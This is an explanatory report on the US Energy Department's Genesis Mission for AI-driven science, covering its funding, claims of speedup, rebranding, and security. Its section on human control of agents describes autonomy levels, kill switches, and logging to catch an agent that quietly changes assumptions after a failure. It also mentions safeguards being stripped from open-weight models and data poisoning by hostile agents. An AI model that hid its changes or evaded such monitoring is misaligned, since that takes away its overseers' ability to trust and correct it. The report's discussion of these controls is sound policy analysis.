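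The money is harder to reconcile than the number of projects. The 12 Phase II awards in October total $159 million. The largest July project, on nuclear energy, is worth $60 million, four times the advertised maximum. Even if every other project received the smallest Phase I award, the portfolio would cost about $360 million. Either DOE has found more than the $293 million it advertised or, more likely, it is relying on future appropriations for the later years of the three-year awards.

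Under the call, Phase I teams that want a larger Phase II award must apply by December 17, 2026. That is less than five months after DOE announced the July selections, and Phase I projects run for nine months, so most teams will have to apply with partial results.

### Prometheus and GridFM 2.0

DOE gives two projects as examples in its anniversary fact sheet. Prometheus, the nuclear project that Idaho National Laboratory leads, is very likely the $60 million award. DOE says it will apply AI to every stage of a nuclear plant's life, from design and licensing to construction and operation. Idaho already develops digital twins, computer models that imitate a real plant or process. Engineers can test a design change on the twin and catch problems, such as a pipe that no longer fits, before they build it.

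DOE has promised a great deal from this work but has not yet reported a result. A three-year project will end too soon to show that a full-size plant is cheaper to run. An earlier test would be whether the partners can prepare a license application in half the time a similar one took. That would be useful, but it would not halve the whole schedule if regulators and builders worked at their old pace.

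Brookhaven National Laboratory leads GridFM 2.0, which has the more precise target of simulating up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours, or nearly 12,000 a second. A scenario might be the failure of two power lines on a hot afternoon. Conventional software solves a large set of equations to find which other lines would then overload. An AI model trained on many such solutions can estimate the answer much faster, though with some error.

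Grid planners could use a billion simulations. A network of 10,000 lines has about 50 million possible pairs of failures, and planners could simulate each pair under 20 combinations of weather and demand. They could then run the slower, more exact software on the few thousand worst cases.

DOE has not published evidence that GridFM 2.0 can do this, or said how often it would miss a dangerous case. Speed alone would also fall well short of the grid challenge's targets, which include improving the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%. A utility that finds a weak point in its network overnight may still wait years for permission to build a new line.

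### What the $5 billion consists of

On July 22, Kratsios announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the mission. According to the White House, more than 15 agencies would contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The announcement does not include a breakdown by agency or the number of years covered, or describe the total as new money. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) also attributes the $5 billion to commitments by federal agencies.

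The total therefore seems to combine money with things that agencies already own. NASA's archive of telescope data is valuable, but the agency can share it without spending that value again. Research awards can also include money that was already planned. For example, if the National Institutes of Health had already planned a $50 million program on cancer data, it could invite applicants to use DOE's platform and count the full $50 million as a commitment to the mission without spending anything extra.

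Most of the $5 billion is probably relabeled existing or planned spending, and none of it has been shown to be new. On the day of the announcement, the White House's most senior science official said that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

The main federal figures overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice:

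| Amount | What it is | Is it new federal money? |
|---|---|---|
| $265 million | AI funding for DOE and NNSA in a July 2025 budget law | Yes, but Congress approved it before the mission existed |
| $320 million | Awards of December 2025 | Partly. Some came from the 2025 law and some from older programs |
| $293 million | The March 2026 call | Probably little of it |
| More than $5 billion | Commitments from over 15 agencies | Not demonstrably |
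| $1.2 billion | 2027 request for DOE's AI and quantum office | No. It would have moved money from hydrogen projects |
| $467.8 million | Ceiling for mission work in a Senate draft for 2027 | Undecided |

### Whether other research is paying for the mission

The administration has asked Congress to cut much of the research that the mission is supposed to accelerate. Its request for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began in October 2026, would cut the Office of Science's budget by 13%, to $7.14 billion, Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. Funding for biological and environmental research would fall by 54%. The proposed one-year cut to NSF is almost as large as the entire $5 billion announcement. NSF's budget would fall from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, Liu (2026) reported in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending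 Headwinds*.

Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that the $293 million call was a good idea but no substitute for NSF, which had funded decades of the research behind today's AI. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents scientists and engineers, asked Congress to reject the Office of Science cut and provide $9.5 billion. The cuts also make the White House's version of the goal harder to reach, because a program that loses 13% of its money has to become 2.3 times as productive to double its output.

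Congress can reject those proposed cuts. The more serious charge is that DOE has already moved money that Congress provided for other research. IFP found that most of the mission's early funding came from DOE's regular budget or from money that the laboratories set aside for research they choose themselves. As Lockwood understands it, DOE took the $293 million from its program offices' research budgets, relabeled it and made those offices compete to win it back.

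In the spring, every physicist who spoke to ScienceInsider also expected the mission to squeeze their programs. *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* (Almeida, 2026) says nuclear physicists learned in March that their program budgets would shrink by about a third, although Congress had kept DOE's science funding fairly steady. That article is a company blog post, which is weak evidence for an internal budget decision, so the size of the cut is doubtful. The general complaint is more credible because it matches what IFP and Lockwood described.

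At the June hearing, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, complained to Wright of a "Genesis tax" on DOE's other research. Wright denied that the mission took money from Office of Science programs, arguing that its AI tools apply to every field of science. That doesn't address Foster's point, because a better AI model may well help a nuclear physicist but does not replace a grant that paid two graduate students.

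Gil also rejected the reports of diverted funds when Zhang interviewed him in November. He and his critics may partly disagree about what counts as diversion. If DOE takes $10 million from a physics program and awards it to physicists who use AI, the money stays in physics, but the program can no longer spend it on anything else. DOE could largely settle the dispute by publishing what each program spent on work outside the mission in fiscal 2025 and 2026. On the evidence so far, the critics are probably right that existing research budgets paid for much of the mission's first year, but the harm to particular fields is still uncertain.

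### Where the 2027 budget stands

The administration did make one large request that would have helped the mission directly. It asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's new Office of AI and Quantum, mainly to support the Lux, Equinox and Solstice supercomputers. The money would have come from a Biden-era program for producing hydrogen fuel. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, according to Wilkinson.

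The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft bills on November 12. Its energy bill would allow DOE to spend up to about $467.8 million on mission-related work across three offices. That is less than 40% of the $1.2 billion, though the two figures cover different things. Senate appropriators have proposed a modest increase for NSF instead of the 55% cut.

Gil has spent months lobbying for more money. He told Wilkinson he had "no bigger priority" in his life than Congress, and had been giving lawmakers of both parties demonstrations and technical help. He said a lack of money was keeping the mission from having the impact it should, though he didn't like complaining about it. He also said the mission could not succeed on the scale he wants unless Congress adopted it as its own.

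In early December, Congress had still not passed a 2027 budget for DOE. The department and its laboratories were running on a temporary measure that holds funding at 2026 levels and expires on December 11. If lawmakers extend it, the mission will probably have to keep drawing on existing research budgets, which Foster and the physicists object to.

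## What officials have said about AI capability and security

Gil bases his case for urgency on how much AI speeds up research. In December 2025 he told the House Science Committee that AI models, compared with traditional systems, give "accelerations of 100x, 1,000x, 10,000x". He said, as Zhang reported, that an adversary that adopted such methods first would be "1,000x better" rather than 10% better. Figures from the laboratories are lower. Grisham put the expected acceleration at 10 to 100 times in priority fields, which is a goal rather than a measurement. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation*, another set of slides, includes the question of what ten-year problem a team could solve in two years with unlimited AI and robotic laboratories, a fivefold speedup. The mission's official goal for the whole country is lower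 still, a doubling.

These figures get smaller as they cover more of the research process. The largest ones most likely describe a single step, replacing a simulation with an AI model, as GridFM 2.0 is meant to do for the electric grid. Suppose a simulation of a fusion fuel capsule takes ten hours on a supercomputer. Researchers run it 2,000 times with different settings to train a model, which might then answer in 3.6 seconds, or 10,000 times faster. They still have to do the 2,000 runs first, so the model saves no computing time if they need only a few hundred answers. Researchers are also often interested in designs unlike those in the training data, for which the model is least reliable.

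### What a 1,000-fold speedup does to a project

Speeding up one step of a project speeds up the whole project by much less. In a ten-month materials project with five months of simulation and five of making and testing samples, a 1,000-fold speedup would cut the simulation to under four hours, but the project would still take five months.

According to Amdahl's law in computer science, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

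| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that share goes 10 times faster | Whole project, if that share goes 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 500 times |

AI must therefore speed up at least 90% of the work to achieve a tenfold gain overall. For a 1,000-fold gain, the work that AI does not speed up could take only about seven hours of the original ten months.

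The rule is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the team does the same project as before. With faster predictions, the team could screen a million compounds instead of a hundred, send better ones to the furnace and waste less time on failures. This is probably the best argument for Gil's enthusiasm. It still doesn't make a country 1,000 times better at science, because an adversary's samples take just as long to cool. AI could meet the mission's own, more modest goal of doubling research productivity by halving the time and cost of a typical project.

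AI's record in late 2026 fits this arithmetic. AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics, which needs no laboratory equipment. On October 18, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a computer-checkable version existed the next day (OpenAI, 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). AI has done worse at less clearly defined work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any of them (Epoch AI, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The models tended to rely on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An agent that runs experiments overnight would need to be good at revising its work and recognizing which results matter.

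### AI as an instrument

Gil complained to FedScoop that discussion of the mission was sometimes "overly centric on the AI", when the mission is about AI "for something", namely science and engineering. In June 2026 he told Nuwer that AI and quantum computing were the new scientific instruments of the age, as telescopes and microscopes once were. He says this description has won over scientists who would otherwise have said AI was not for them.

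The mission's main funding competition gives AI a more central role. In its slides, Livermore advises applicants that they must show an "AI advantage", meaning that AI could deliver something traditional methods cannot. It warns that a proposal with AI "bolted onto" an existing research plan will not win. This requirement is reasonable for a program that exists to promote AI. But if the money came out of ordinary research budgets, as critics say, a physicist whose best idea needs no AI has lost a chance of funding, despite what Gil says about putting science first.

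### Why DOE now says "Super Intelligence"

On July 22, 2026, the Department of Energy announced projects for "AI-driven" discovery. On September 29, Trump signed an executive order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). By October 8, the department was making awards to advance "Super Intelligence (SI)".

The order directs all executive departments to replace "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. It defines SI as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people.

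The Department of Energy's page *What is Super Intelligence?* describes ordinary machine learning, whereas the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect beyond human abilities. The page dates DOE's work on the foundations of machine learning to the 1960s and also mentions "the global AI race". Giella noted that half of the 12 Office of Science projects in the October announcement have "AI" in their names.

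The new wording is promotional, and it can mislead. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, presumably in the industry's sense. Under the order's definition, such a ban would shut down every AI project in the mission. The definition may yet change, because Trump gave the science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported. That period ended on November 28. The September order itself left existing legal definitions alone, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

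Five days after signing the order, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the Force would reach out to AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organizations. Its only clear link to the Genesis Mission is their shared vocabulary, which DOE uses because of the September order.

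### Rivalry with China

DOE officials use "security" for matters ranging from competition with China to login rules. Gil talks most about China. He fears "strategic surprise", a sudden advance by a rival that the United States could not counter in time. In April 2026 he said that such an advance could be "beyond your ability to recover", Liu reported. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, Spears, the mission's technical director, promises "innovation overmatch", the ability to deal with new threats faster than adversaries can.

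This argument does not depend on the 1,000-fold figure. A single discovery, such as a sensor that finds submarines in the open ocean, could be enough if the other side needed years to respond. The main danger would then be delay. Gil told Congress that the "one single failure mode" he saw was not moving fast enough, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*.

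In a memo that Liu described, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued instead that the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through research and production, which may not be the one that builds the best system. Gil has been especially vocal about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers. On Ding's view, skills and ties between universities and industry matter at least as much, so the proposed 55% cut to NSF looks like a serious mistake even if every supercomputer arrives on time.

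The mission includes both a training goal and new supercomputers. Although Trump's order refers to a race, it does not require DOE to compare American progress with China's. In the remarks Liu reported, Gil asked how fast China was moving but gave no estimate. The public argument therefore rests mainly on what a rival might do.

### Nuclear weapons work

NNSA's first security concern is the nuclear stockpile. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so weapons scientists rely on simulations and smaller experiments to judge whether aging warheads would still work. Fast AI models could let them examine many more cases. Errors would also be harder to catch, because scientists can't check a prediction by detonating a warhead. The order does not give AI a role in decisions to use the weapons.

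Within about a week of the mission's launch, NNSA asked for outside information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security". Congress had already given it $115 million for AI in the 2025 budget law. NNSA also supplied nine of the 33 topics that DOE shortlisted for its list of challenges, according to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. But the slides do not list NNSA as the sponsor of any of the 17 scientific topics in the March 2026 call for proposals, so weapons work probably goes on mostly outside the open competition.

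The order requires the platform to follow classification rules, and Gil told Congress that some of the mission's models would be classified. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to find out how well AI performs in this work.

### Protecting data and models

Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, is most specific about access. The Secretary must run the platform in line with classification rules, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity standards. Outside partners must meet "uniform and stringent" rules for handling data, including privacy and export controls. DOE must also vet users to "the highest standards", which the order leaves DOE to define.

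The data team plans separate security levels, which Grisham labels green, yellow and red, presumably running from open to highly restricted. These levels help when each dataset is clearly either sensitive or harmless, but some datasets become sensitive only in combination. For example, one laboratory might publish its purchases of an unusual metal, another its furnace schedule and a third its engineers' travel records. Together, these might reveal when and where DOE is making a weapon component.

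Security specialists call this the mosaic effect, and AI agents make it worse. A person with permission to see all three files might never think of comparing them, but an agent could compare thousands overnight. Rules that were safe for human readers may be too loose for agents. The order had told the Secretary to develop a plan by March 24, 2026, for adding outside datasets with suitable cybersecurity measures. In May, Grisham still listed mosaic effects, the difference between human and agent access, and a cybersecurity framework among the challenges the mission had to tackle.

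Gil has been more reassuring about attacks that use AI. Early in 2026 he told FedScoop that everything in the mission had included "a red-team, blue-team element" from the first day. A red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and both learn from the result. Gil said both teams would use the most powerful AI available, and that the demonstrations he had just seen already included the practice.

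An attacker could do damage without stealing anything. For example, a hostile agent could change a few melting points in a materials database and cause a laboratory's robots to spend weeks on useless alloys. DOE takes such threats seriously enough that it made security for AI-driven research one of the 21 topics in the March call, covering model weights, the origin of data and the decisions of automated laboratories. DOE was therefore still commissioning basic research on how to protect such systems while it was building one. According to Gil, the teams rehearse attacks, but he did not say how often those attacks succeed.

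### Misuse of biological research

Writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) warned in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that AI and automated laboratories could make it easier to manipulate or enhance dangerous pathogens. The mission's order does not mention this danger. Tools that help scientists design vaccines can also help people make viruses more harmful.

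The federal rules were inadequate to deal with this. In May 2025 Trump had ordered new policies on risky pathogen research and on screening DNA orders, in which companies that make DNA check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism. By December the government had banned some funding but had not finished several of the promised policies. The mission's order names biotechnology as a priority and relies on general requirements for security, vetting and compliance with the law. The concern has grown since the list of challenges expanded further into health and biology in July 2026.

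DOE says it is developing adversarial tests in which testers try to get AI models to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This is useful work, but DOE's description gives no results and no score at which it would withhold a model. Testing also cannot close the gap that most worried Sokhansanj and Arnold, which is that federal rules can govern government-funded research but may not reach a private scientist who takes a federal model and does the laboratory work independently.

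### Human control of agents

In December 2025, members of Congress asked Gil about the dangers of AI agents with unbounded abilities and the risk of adversaries reverse-engineering the mission's models. His reply, as reported by FedScoop, addressed the second concern better than the first. He promised "a tremendous amount" of protection, but said that success depended on the country's ability to "execute and run faster".

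The laboratories have been more direct. Grisham promises that the platform "keeps humans in control while removing workflow bottlenecks". These two aims conflict when the bottleneck is a person who has to approve something, as it often is.

To balance capability and security, a working meeting on the mission's agents advised builders to give each agent the least autonomy its task needs, and to allow more only as evidence of reliability grows. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's slides set out four levels of autonomy. These are recommendations, not DOE rules.

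| Level | Example | Minimum controls that the meeting advised |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploration | Searching the literature, helping with code | Activity log, spending cap, list of permitted tools; human review optional |
| 2. Supervised work | A series of simulations with an uncertain path | Review of the plan, checkpoints, approval for costly steps |
| 3. Proven routine | Preparing data, running standard tests | Fixed workflow and software versions, repeat testing, signed outputs |
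| 4. Equipment or safety | Operating an instrument | Fixed protocol, minimal access rights, independent monitoring, kill switch |

An agent that adjusts a microscope would be at level 4. People control it by fixing the procedure in advance, watching readings that the agent cannot alter, and stopping the machine if something goes wrong. The controls at this level do not explicitly include human approval of each step. They seem sensible for an overnight experiment, provided that someone is available to stop the machine.

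The meeting also recommended keeping a full record of every serious run, including the agent's plans, errors and tool use, and any human intervention. Reviewers would judge both the answer and how the agent reached it, checking, for instance, whether it had permission to use the data and whether it had quietly changed an assumption after a failure. If DOE made these recommendations binding, its promise of human control would be much easier to check.

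### The open-weight model

In August 2026 DOE announced a plan that tests its views on both capability and security. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that DOE is developing a scientific foundation model, Genesis-Science-1, with the AI company Arcee. The model will be open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that determine its behavior, run it on their own computers and modify it. DOE invited contributions to the initial training by August 14 and to later fine-tuning by August 25, and planned further rounds about every three months.

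DOE argues that shared infrastructure will speed up research. A university could run an open model without paying for each question or sending unpublished data to a company. Other scientists could repeat a result with the same version years later, even if the supplier had gone out of business. An open model would also ease the worry that AI companies will learn from the laboratories' questions.

The security objection to releasing a model is that DOE cannot take it back once people have downloaded it. An adversary could download it instead of having to steal or reverse-engineer it. Users can remove its safeguards with further training, and the platform's vetting rules do not help if the model runs elsewhere. A model may also reproduce parts of its training data, so the mosaic problem applies to that data.

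Gil came closest to answering this eight months before the plan, when he told Congress that some models would be open-weight and others classified. The division is sound in principle, but a model trained only on unclassified papers could still give dangerous help with biology. DOE would need to test each model before release, with its safeguards removed, and compare it with models people can already download. If similar models are freely available, releasing another adds little risk. DOE's adversarial testing could do this, but the department's description of that work does not mention Genesis-Science-1.

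The plan is also hard to reconcile with Gil's warnings about China. If a lead in scientific AI could decide the contest between the two countries, DOE should be reluctant to publish a model that gives the United States that lead. Openness makes more sense if Ding is right that the country that uses AI most widely will win. An open model of moderate ability, trained on public data, would probably do more good than harm, but the case for releasing one trained on the laboratories' best unpublished data is much weaker.
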